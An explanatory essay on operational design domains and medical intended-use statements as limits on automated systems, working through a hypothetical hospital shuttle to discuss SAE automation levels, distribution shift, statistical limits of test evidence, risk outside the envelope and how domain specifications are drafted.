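# Operational design domains and intended-use statements as limits on automated systems

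## What it means to tie automatic operation to stated conditions

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day, for which engineers design an automated system, usually a vehicle. The counterpart for medical devices is the intended-use statement, in which a manufacturer states what a device is for. Both describe where a system may work. They exist because people test a system under only some conditions, and a vehicle's good result on a dry road is weak evidence of how it will perform on an icy one.

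Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital. The town lets it run on roads the operator has mapped in advance, in clear weather and light rain, but not in snow. Nobody in a control room approves each turn or stop.

The shuttle therefore has automation authority, meaning permission to decide or act without a person approving each action. The town gave that permission because the operator provided evidence from months of trips on those same roads with a safety driver aboard, from simulated trips, and from track tests with dummies stepping off the kerb. Evidence that a system performs acceptably under given conditions is called its validation. The conditions in the permit make up the shuttle's envelope, a term that covers both operational design domains and intended-use limits. All the conditions must hold at once, so a mapped road under snow is outside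 the envelope, and so is an unmapped lane on a sunny day.

Suppose rain turns to snow halfway along the route, and conditions no longer meet the envelope. This is the exit, and it happens whether or not the shuttle's sensors detect the change. Something must then take over, which is called the fallback. The shuttle has no driver aboard, so it automatically pulls into a bay, switches on its hazard lights and waits for a technician. Engineers call this stable stopped state a minimal risk condition.

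### Who takes over when the snow starts

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for dividing the work between person and machine. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. J3016 defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), which differ mostly in who does which part of the driving and who performs the fallback. Four of the levels matter here, and the January snow illustrates the differences between them well.

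In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed while a person supervises at all times. If it starts to snow, that person has to notice, judge that the feature no longer suits the road, and take over driving. The system has little authority to act on its own, because a person has to watch every steering correction even though it makes them without approval.

A Level 3 system does all of the driving inside its domain. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise but must take over on request. When the snow begins, the system issues that request and keeps driving for at least several seconds. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of J3016, sets this minimum.

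The shuttle is a Level 4 system. At Level 4, the system handles its own fallback inside its domain, so anyone in the vehicle is a passenger and may be asleep.

A Level 5 vehicle has no domain limits, so it keeps driving in ordinary snow. Its standard of comparison is a typically skilled human driver, so it would pull over and wait in a white-out that such a driver could not manage.

SAE International says its level numbers do not rank systems by sophistication, and it gives airport shuttles as an example. Driverless people movers have run on enclosed courses for decades. They count as Level 4 because the system does all of the driving and handles its own fallback. This is comparatively easy to achieve when physical barriers keep traffic and pedestrians away and the course never changes. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, poses a far harder technical problem despite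 its lower number. A buyer or regulator therefore learns rather little from "Level 4" alone. An accurate description needs both the level and the domain, a pair that SAE International calls a usage specification.

The levels also differ in who keeps the feature within its operational design domain. SAE International describes Level 3 and Level 4 features as monitoring their own limits and preventing operation outside them. At Level 2, the driver decides when using the feature is appropriate. The boundary of the domain is not always sharp. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by relying on a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person to take over. SAE International does not necessarily count the short stretch as an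 exit from the domain, so where the domain ends depends partly on how the engineers have programmed the system to handle such lapses.

### Where the two traditions come from

The term "operational design domain" is recent. The first edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), instead used "driving mode" to mean a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or creeping through a traffic jam. That term does not obviously cover conditions such as snow, darkness or a missing map. By the second edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the SAE committee preferred "operational design domain" for many of the same uses. In 2021 it advised against using "driving mode" at all because it considered the term imprecise and found that it left out many relevant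 conditions.

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a scheme of automation levels in 2013. SAE International largely adopted it and added Level 5, the only automated level without a domain. Regulators quickly adopted the new term "operational design domain". According to the National Law Review, US federal guidance of 2016 suggested that manufacturers define and document a domain for each automated system, covering road types, geographic areas, speed range and environmental conditions, and explain it in plain language in the owner's manual.

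Intended use has a longer history, which began with fraudulent medical devices. The US Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not cover devices. In the following decades, sellers offered nose straighteners, height-stretching machines, and a belt with a disc of supposed radium that would prevent appendicitis, as *Medical Device and Radiological Health Regulations Come of Age* (Rados, 2006) describes. Many of these products were objectionable because of the claims made for them. Congress brought devices under federal law in 1938, allowing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to go to court over a device that was defective or had false or misleading labelling, but not to require tests before sale. Devices remained so close to drugs in law that Senator Bennett Champ Clark of Missouri compared the arrangement to calling a sheep's tail a leg, according to *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get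 Wrong?* (O'Reilly, 2019). After Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, this overlap let the FDA impose drug-style approval on some products that would now count as devices, as the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 introduced review before sale for devices as such. O'Reilly, who negotiated for the device industry as a junior lawyer, traces the amendments first to a government study group that in 1970 reported 10,000 device injuries over ten years, 751 of them fatal. He then points to pacemaker failures that alarmed a Florida congressman with many retired constituents. The amendments sorted devices into three classes by risk. Intended use helps determine the class, as Medical Design Briefs' *FDA Notes 40th Anniversary of Medical Device Amendments* points out, so a manufacturer's statement of purpose affects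 how much evidence it must provide.

Engineers devised the operational design domain to describe a machine and its surroundings, and a sensor could in principle check many of its terms. Intended use grew out of efforts to hold sellers to their claims, and its terms describe purposes and patients. A scanner may be unable to detect why a doctor has switched it on. Mark Barnett, an FDA official whom Rados interviewed, said that the safety of most devices depends largely on people using them properly. The safety of a driverless shuttle depends much less on how people use it.

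Aviation's flight envelope is an older concept related to both operational design domains and intended-use statements. It is the range of speeds, altitudes and structural loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Its limits are comparatively easy to state and monitor because they are numbers and the cockpit has instruments for them. A condition such as "light rain" is harder because someone must first choose a number to define it.

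### Can it, has anyone shown it, may it?

"The shuttle does not run in snow" can mean that the shuttle would fail in snow. It can also mean that nobody has tested it there, or that the town forbids it. These are claims about capability, validation and permission, and people slide between them constantly. For the shuttle they come apart like this:

| Conditions | Can it cope? | Has anyone shown that it can? | May it run? |
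| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mapped road, light rain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mapped road, thin snow | Perhaps | No | No |
| Mapped road in the next town, clear weather | Yes | Yes, in trials | No, the next town has issued no permit |
| Mapped road, clear evening, low sun ahead | No | No | Yes |

The second row shows a typical limit. The shuttle might handle thin snow well, but the operator has no evidence either way, and the town has chosen not to test the shuttle in snow with passengers aboard.

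The limit in the third row is not technical. SAE International allows a domain to reflect a manufacturer's revenue plans or appetite for risk as well as what the technology can do, so a restriction is not reliable evidence of a technical weakness. A vehicle able to drive on every road in the United States would still count as Level 5 if the law kept it out of Canada and Mexico.

The fourth row is the dangerous one. The permit's writers overlooked light, so the permit allows operation in conditions that the evidence doesn't cover and the system can't handle. The example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles comes from Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for developers from a safety programme at the University of York. Hawkins warns that if the description of the domain leaves out a condition that matters, the people gathering the safety evidence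 may never consider it.

A level number settles none of the three questions. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. A prototype shuttle on its first public trials, with a safety driver ready to grab the wheel, is already Level 4 in SAE International's terms because it was designed to be. Yet its validation has barely begun, and it is permitted to drive only under supervision. Meeting one road it cannot handle does not reduce a Level 5 feature to Level 4. J3016 is a vocabulary, and SAE International attaches no requirements or judgement of safety to it, so permission has to come from someone else.

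The definition of the domain is just as loose. SAE International defines it as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", which describes what the designers intended. On that wording alone, a company could declare a broad domain based on its plans. Hawkins instead starts from the conditions under which developers can demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely, and advises them to add restrictions wherever the demonstration falls short. Tying automation authority to stated conditions makes sense as a safety measure only on Hawkins's approach, which limits permission to the conditions that have been validated.

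Validation also applies to only one system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that a design domain is a property of a specific vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. Snow is outside this shuttle's design domain, but the domain of a competitor's shuttle with different sensors might include it. If the operator fits new cameras, the old test results will not automatically carry over.

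In medicine, the seller and the doctor are separate parties, so a limit on what a company may market is not the same as a limit on how clinicians use it. When a clinician uses a device authorised for at least one purpose for a different one, the FDA calls this "unapproved use of an approved product". In the proposed rule *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2020), the agency wrote that it would not regard a firm as intending such a use solely because the firm knew about it. Many medical devices also work on any patient, including those outside the authorised use, whereas a shuttle's software can prevent it from starting in snow.

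### When the conditions hold but the mix changes

Even with permission and evidence in step, there is a way for the evidence to go stale that involves no exit at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shuttle brakes too late at 1 in 10,000 crossings by adults and at 1 in 1,000 crossings by children. During the test months children made 2% of the crossings. The overall rate per 10,000 crossings was then

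$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$$

In September a primary school opens beside the route, and the children's share rises to 30%. The rate becomes

$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 10 = 3.7$$

The shuttle now brakes late about three times as often. Its software is unchanged, the maps are correct and the sky is clear, so every condition in the permit still holds, but the shuttle now meets a different mix of situations. A difference between the mix of inputs in training or testing and the mix in use is called a distribution shift.

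An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the training data, and it can occur inside the envelope. A child dressed as a cardboard robot, crossing a mapped road in sunshine, could well be one, even though the envelope covers those conditions. The reverse can also happen. If the developer trained the shuttle's software partly on footage from a snowier city, a snow-covered street may resemble the training data and still lie outside the permit. The envelope, which people define in words about roads and weather, need not match the limits of the training data, which nobody defined.

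## The argument for conditional authority, and what testing can support

The case for giving the shuttle automation authority only on mapped roads, in clear weather or light rain, rests on six premises:

1. Good test results inside the envelope predict good performance there.
2. Someone can state the envelope precisely.
3. The system, or someone watching it, can detect an exit in time.
4. Something safer is ready to take over.
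5. The limits bind the people who use the system.
6. Whoever sets the limits revises them on evidence.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. A shuttle with an excellent test record and a perfect snow sensor is still dangerous if its only possible response to snow is to stop on a level crossing. The later premises also need to be established. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes defining an operational design domain as still challenging, although several regulatory frameworks depend on it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats exits from that domain as inevitable for any vehicle in an open environment, even when its developers work hard to prevent them.

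Premise 1 is that the shuttle will do well in these conditions because it did well when engineers tested it in them. This inference can fail even if no one cheated or made a mistake in the test, although it sounds close to a tautology.

### A set of conditions and an average over them

Any given hour of driving either meets the conditions in the shuttle's permit or does not. A test result is an average over the hours tested, so it can depend on how many of them were clear and how many were rainy. The new school on the shuttle's route changed a similar proportion by adding child pedestrians, but weather is a starker example.

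Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the shuttle has 1 harmful failure per million hours in clear weather and 20 per million hours in light rain. During the test it rained 10% of the time, so the overall rate per million hours was

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.9$$

The operator then runs the same shuttle through a wet autumn in which it rains half the time:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 20 = 10.5$$

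The risk is now more than three and a half times as high. As with the school, no exit has occurred, so even a perfect exit detector would not have triggered at any point in the autumn.

Software engineers have a name for the missing ingredient. An operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs that a program will meet in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, observe that an operational design domain resembles an operational profile without the distribution. They define risk as the probability that a driving scenario drawn at random from that distribution ends in failure. With a finite list of conditions, where condition $i$ takes up a share $p_i$ of the hours and has failure rate $r_i$, the same idea becomes

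$$R = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

An envelope settles which conditions may appear in the sum. It leaves the shares open.

The difference matters even for one vehicle in one city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, model autumn–winter and spring–summer driving on the same roads as two separate distributions. In their worked example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the autumn–winter distribution and 9% of the spring–summer one. Language models show the same effect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the weighted average would be about 87% correct. With the proportions reversed, it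 would be about 59%.

The figure of 2.9 failures per million hours therefore depends on both the shuttle and the weather in the test year. Publishing the two underlying rates, 1 and 20, would be more useful, because anyone with a rainfall forecast could then estimate the overall rate. Even the separate rates would not show how severe the failures are. *When and How Severely* (2026), which tests driving models that combine vision, language and action, found that the model could tolerate the same amount of disturbance in passing manoeuvres as at stop signals, but that beyond this threshold the effects were mild for passing and severe for stop signals.

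### How far a change of mix can raise the risk

An operator that knows only its overall rate can still put a ceiling on the damage. Write $p_i$ for the old share of each condition and $q_i$ for the new one. Then

$$R_{\text{new}} = \sum_i q_i r_i = \sum_i \frac{q_i}{p_i}\, p_i r_i \;\le\; \left(\max_i \frac{q_i}{p_i}\right) R_{\text{old}}$$

The new risk is at most the old risk times the largest factor by which any condition became more frequent. Rain went from 10% to 50% of the shuttle's hours, a factor of 5, so the new risk is at most 5 × 2.9 = 14.5 failures per million hours. The actual figure is 10.5.

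Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a more general inequality that yields this one as a limiting case, and show that theirs is almost tight. The worst case occurs when all the failures happen in the condition whose share of operating hours grew the most. If the shuttle had never failed in clear weather and had failed 29 times per million hours in rain, its test rate would still have been 2.9, and its rate in the wet autumn would have been exactly 14.5.

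The inequality assumes that the rates $r_i$ stay the same, so a software update can invalidate it. It also gives no ceiling for a condition that was absent from the test. Snow had a share of zero in the shuttle's test, so its ratio is infinite, and no amount of clean driving in July limits the risk from snow in January. This seems to be the best mathematical reason for having envelopes. Good results carry over to a different mix of tested conditions, weakened by a factor that can be calculated, but extending them to untested conditions requires some further argument. However, the permit's envelope may not match the conditions tested. The low evening sun that the permit's writers forgot is inside the envelope, but it was also absent from the test, so its ratio is infinite too.

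Broad categories can hide such gaps. "Rain" includes both drizzle at noon and steady rain at night, and the share of steady night rain can rise tenfold while the total hours of rain stay the same. Some conditions fall between categories. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman gives the example of a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped. A system trained on dry days and wet days might arbitrarily treat it as either.

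A developer who has results for individual cases can give a more precise figure than the ceiling. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes measuring a fixed model on its worst subpopulation above a chosen size, such as 20% of the data. For the shuttle, the worst 20% of test hours are all the rainy hours plus an equal number of clear ones. The failure rate in those hours is 10.5 per million, the same as in the wet autumn. If the operator had published that rate with the test results, the town would have been warned.

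Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Good test results inside the envelope predict good performance there if the mix of conditions in use stays close to the mix in testing, or if the operator knows the rate for each condition and can recalculate the overall rate for the new mix.

### How long a clean record has to be

All of this takes the rates as known, whereas in practice the operator has to estimate them. The best outcome it can hope for is a test with no failures. Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful failure in any one hour, and assume that it is the same in every hour and that the hours are independent. The chance of $n$ clean hours in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

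$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 2.9 per million hours, the shuttle needs about a million hours without a failure, which would take one vehicle running twelve hours a day well over 200 years. The months of trips that satisfied the town are far too few. Two shuttles on that timetable log about 4,400 hours in six months, and six months without a failure would rule out only rates above roughly 700 per million hours.

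A run without failures is also hard to achieve. A shuttle with a true rate of 2.9 failures per million hours would get through a million hours without a failure only about 5% of the time. To have a 74% chance of passing, it would have to be ten times safer than the test is meant to establish.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous vehicles would, at best, have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Reported injuries and crashes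 are more common, so a few million miles are enough to test for them if none occur. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before the vehicles went on sale.

Evidence from outside a road test can reduce the number of miles the test requires. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method that makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with what an assessor is prepared to assert in advance. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and separately verified system can always bring them to a stop. The cars then need 69 million death-free miles, instead of 275 million, to support a claim of parity with human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident, they need 476 million. Because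 the required mileage varies by a factor of seven with the assessor's prior confidence, a regulator would do well to ask what that confidence is based on.

The same method shows that a safety record from one setting can be weak evidence about another. Suppose a company has 69 million clean miles in one city and wants to make the same claim in a second. If it is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs about 19 million further clean miles there. If it is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because its confidence in the design does not fully carry over. In the seasonal example of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old season provide about as much evidence of safety in the new season as 120 failure-free scenarios in the new season itself.

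The rule of three also applies to parts of a test. Drug-safety specialists can use it for age and sex subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the shuttle runs for a million failure-free hours and 10% of them are rainy, it has only 100,000 hours of testing in rain. The upper bound for rain is therefore 30 failures per million hours, ten times the bound of 3 for the whole test.

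It is also optimistic to assume that each hour of driving is independent evidence of safety. Koopman warns that a power cut could put many robotaxis in unfamiliar situations at once. If a thousand cars meet dead traffic lights in the same hour, they don't provide a thousand independent hours of evidence, and a fleet can look safe for years before its first such power cut.

### Conditions that nobody has met yet

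Long test logs contain things that happened once, such as a sofa in the road or a swan on a roundabout. These one-off events allow an estimate of how much remains unseen. The method dates from a 1953 paper that Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, credit to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If $n$ observations contain $N_1$ types that occurred exactly once, the estimated probability that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen is

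$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose the operator sorts 10,000 road encounters into types and finds 40 types that occurred only once (again, the figures are invented). The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 0.4%. This is because, if we removed one encounter from the log at random, there would be a 40 in 10,000 chance that the remaining 9,999 contained no other encounter of its type.

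The bias of the estimate is at most $1/n$. Rajaraman and colleagues also derive its expected squared error. If another 20 types occurred exactly twice, their formula gives a typical error of about 0.09 percentage points for the shuttle. That is respectable, but it depends on independent observations, and a shuttle's observations are not independent when it passes the same roadworks every day for a month. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also reports that no estimator of the unseen share is consistent for every possible distribution. When the true share is very small, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor, so testers must also rely on assumptions about the distribution.

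Somebody also has to decide what counts as a type. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. In another, a construction worker holds up a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should stop at the first sign and drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait at the second until the worker turns the sign round. If the operator logs pedestrians, poles and signs separately, it will find nothing new in either scene.

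The value of testing and repair depends on how the unseen events are distributed. Suppose 1% of trips involve a surprise, there are 100 equally common types of surprise, and engineers fix every type they see. After 100,000 trips, they will have seen each type about ten times and fixed practically all of them. If there were a million equally common types instead, the same trips would produce about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing them all would reduce the rate of surprises by only about a thousandth. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that real roads might resemble the second case, known as a heavy-tailed distribution, and that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may then never reach acceptable safety.

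Developers have mostly responded by constructing dangerous situations in simulators or on test tracks, as the shuttle's operator did with its dummies at the kerb. Such tests are often good at finding faults but less informative about how much the faults matter. Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can cover its whole list of scenarios and still not know the probability of a crash per random scenario or mile. They recall a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing a few that appear every five years, and ordinary driving tends to reveal the frequent ones. Zhao and colleagues find that neither constructed scenarios nor ordinary driving is always the better test. Constructed scenarios can support an estimate of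 risk if the tester knows how common each kind of scenario is, as given by the shares $p_i$.

The vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 requires developers to assess the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. For the unknown scenarios, they must show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk is acceptable. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) suggests that if hazards follow a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones might be prohibitively expensive, even for a vehicle that is actually safe enough.

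### Risk inside and outside the envelope

Tests inside the envelope cover only part of what happens in service. A fuller account divides the shuttle's hours into three groups, which are hours when conditions are within the envelope, hours when they are outside it and something detects the exit, and hours when they are outside it and nothing does. The figures below are also invented for illustration.

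| Hours of operation | Share of hours | Failures per million hours | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the envelope | 98% | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| Outside, detected | 1.8% | 10 | 0.18 |
| Outside, undetected | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| All hours | 100% | | 5.02 |

A town that looked only at the test result would estimate the risk at 2.9, when it is about 5.0. The undetected hours account for about 40% of the total, although they would add up to less than a day in a year of continuous running. If engineers eliminated every failure inside the envelope, the rate would still be about 2.2. If they detected half of the hours now missed and handled them as well as the ones already detected, the total would fall to about 4.0.

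The figure of 1,000 is the hardest to support with evidence. Tests inside the envelope provide no evidence for it, just as driving in July provides none about driving in snow. The 0.2% is nearly as hard to support, because the shuttle's log of exits omits any exit the shuttle missed. The operator would need an independent record, such as weather-station data or video reviewed afterwards. The split of the 2% of outside hours between detected and undetected depends on the runtime monitor, and the measured performance of such monitors varies a good deal.

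These categories do not correspond to the Good–Turing estimate. An unfamiliar encounter can happen on a mapped road in sunshine, and the 2.9 figure includes its risk only if the test was long enough to contain events of that kind.

### Why not just count the crashes?

A sceptic could call most of this bookkeeping unnecessary, because passengers and pedestrians care about the crash rate of 5.0. Once enough vehicles are running, anyone can measure that rate by counting crashes, without a list of conditions or a theory of monitors. The count includes crashes involving the swan, an unnoticed exit from the design domain, or a failed fallback.

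The record of the robotaxi company Waymo makes this a serious position, because it is hard to think of an envelope document that would be equally good evidence of safety. Waymo's mileage figures for five US areas add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). An earlier analysis by Waymo (2026), covering 220 million miles, gave very similar percentages and counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

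But this record comes from a particular mix of conditions too. Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets in the places where it operates. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) asks of any such claim, "Compared to which driver, when, where?" The cars also had human support. Koopman describes current robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human, since remote assistants help with situations that the software cannot resolve. The crash count is evidence about cars operating with those restrictions and that support, so it is not a reason to remove them.

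The total is also spread unevenly across cities. Waymo's cars had driven 92 million of those miles in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta. By the rule of three, 8.6 million miles without a death would still leave an upper bound of about 35 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 30 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Any strong claim about deaths in Atlanta therefore has to rely on data from the other cities, and on an argument that their roads and weather are similar enough to Atlanta's.

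Timing is also a problem, because crash statistics become informative only after a regulator has granted authority, so the first million driverless miles had to go ahead on weaker evidence. A narrow envelope limits what can go wrong in the meantime. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator deploys in stages and uses safe operation so far to support a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead.

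A long crash record is better evidence than any set of tests when the same vehicles stay in the same cities, with much the same mix of conditions. A regulator has to give that record less weight when the vehicles enter a new city or face their first winter, and cannot tell how much less without knowing which conditions the record covers and how common each one was.

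## How an operational design domain is written for a vehicle

Premise 2 of the argument for conditional authority is that someone can state the envelope precisely. Vehicle engineers have a standard definition and vocabulary for doing this, so their documents are a fair test of the premise.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These conditions may include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics", but the list is open-ended.

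A domain applies to a single feature, and one car can have several features, such as cruise control for motorways, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 automated parking, each with its own domain. SAE International states that each feature has only one domain, however many variables it involves, and that the feature works as designed only when all of those variables meet their criteria. Some features need other traffic. In one example from SAE International, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature reaches the end of its domain when the jam clears, and a person then has to drive.

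If $x_i$ is the current value of attribute $i$, and $A_i$ is the set of values allowed for it, the simplest possible domain is

$$D = \{x : x_i \in A_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

In real domains, the values that engineers allow for one attribute often depend on another. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) describes a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h without rain but only 40 km/h in rain.

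### The standard list of attributes

The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) organises attributes into a hierarchy with three groups at the top. It grew out of a British specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). The sample limits below come from that specification.

| Group | What belongs in it | Sample limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
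| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed position, such as roads, lanes, junctions, signs and roadworks | Lanes at least 3.7 m wide; asphalt or concrete only |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light and data connections | Rain up to 10 mm per hour; wind up to 15 m per second |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Pedestrians and animals allowed; a maximum speed |

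A few features fall into surprising categories. A movable bridge is classed as scenery because its location is fixed, even when its deck is raised, and a mobile-data signal is classed as an environmental condition, along with fog.

Developers can stop at any level of the hierarchy, but a broad term commits them to everything beneath it. Under the ISO draft, a developer who writes only "rain" has included every intensity of rain, up to what Khastgir classes as a cloudburst, at more than 100 mm per hour. A developer whose system can handle only light rain has to specify light rain. This rule is sensible because it gives developers a reason to be specific.

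### Allowed, excluded and unmentioned

A domain can list either the conditions it allows, with everything else outside, or the conditions it excludes, with everything else inside. The choice determines how the domain treats conditions the writer forgot. If the shuttle's permit allows only "asphalt", a newly laid brick crossing is outside the domain, but if the permit excludes only "gravel", the same crossing is inside.

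Many domains list both what is allowed and what is excluded. Khastgir's sample text has lines beginning "we allow" and "we do not allow", followed by exceptions, such as no motorways in rain. It allows asphalt and concrete surfaces and excludes cobblestones, gravel and granite setts. Earth and sand, which his taxonomy also names as surfaces, are on neither list, so a reader cannot tell whether the vehicle may use a sandy track.

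The same document shows how easily a writer can misstate a limit. One line allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally permits only bends with a radius under 2 mm. Khastgir presumably meant a curvature below 1/500 per metre, or a radius of more than 500 m. Another example describes a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park twice, as a checklist and as text. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text allows both without mentioning depth.

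Machine-readable formats should catch some of these mistakes. *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021) presents a language in which a specification must classify every situation as inside or outside the domain. ASAM (2025), an association that sets standards for automotive testing and simulation, has published a format called OpenODD, which lets users convert a domain from structured text into a spreadsheet. The park trial lost its depth limit at roughly this step. A formal language can force the writer to choose a default for sandy tracks, but it helps much less with an attribute left out of the taxonomy, such as light in the town's original permit, because an allow-list protects only against missing values of the attributes it covers.

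### A domain for the shuttle, and three awkward days

With invented thresholds, a first draft for the shuttle between the station and the hospital might read:

- We allow the mapped route between the station and the hospital.
- We allow dry weather, and rain below 2.5 mm per hour averaged over one minute at the shuttle.
- We allow speeds up to 30 km/h in dry weather and 20 km/h in rain.
- We allow daylight and street-lit darkness, except when the sun is ahead of the shuttle and less than 15° above the horizon.
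- We allow motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and animals.
- We do not allow snow, ice or fog.
- Anything we have not allowed is outside the domain.

The line about the sun repairs the gap in the town's original permit. The draft looks reasonably careful, and it still fails quickly.

On Monday a shower stops while the shuttle is under way. The weather now counts as dry, so the speed limit rises to 30 km/h, although the road is as wet as it was a minute ago. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle travelling at speed $v$ needs a braking distance of

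$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the wet road has a friction coefficient of 0.4, the braking distance is 3.9 m at 20 km/h and 8.8 m at 30 km/h. The draft thus lets the shuttle more than double its braking distance because the rain has stopped. Khastgir's taxonomy avoids this by listing wet roads, standing water and flooding as surface conditions, separately from rainfall. The operator can add a line that keeps the limit at 20 km/h on any wet road. It then needs some way to measure wetness, which a rain gauge does not provide.

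If a water company closes one lane and sets out cones, one engineer could argue that the shuttle is still inside its domain because it is on its mapped route, and another that it is outside because no line of the domain definition allows roadworks. J3016 has examples that support either choice. In one, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and carries on after a remote assistant sends it a new path. In another, a feature is designed only for roads that are not under construction. The shuttle's operator has to decide, and could allow a closure if the cones leave at least 3 m of the shuttle's own side of the road open. Khastgir puts refuse collection in the same group as roadworks, so a strict exclusion of temporary obstructions could also halt the service on every collection day.

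On Wednesday the traffic lights by the hospital fail and a police officer directs traffic by hand. The road, weather, light and speed are all within the limits of the draft, which also allows pedestrians such as the officer. The shuttle may still do the wrong thing because it does not understand the officer's gesture. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, describe this as a general gap, since a domain specifies where a system may operate but not what it must be able to do there. They propose a separate taxonomy of behaviour to fill it. Under J3016, the system remains responsible for interpreting the officer. For example, an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign does not become a remote driver under its definitions, and the announcement is only another condition for the system to sense.

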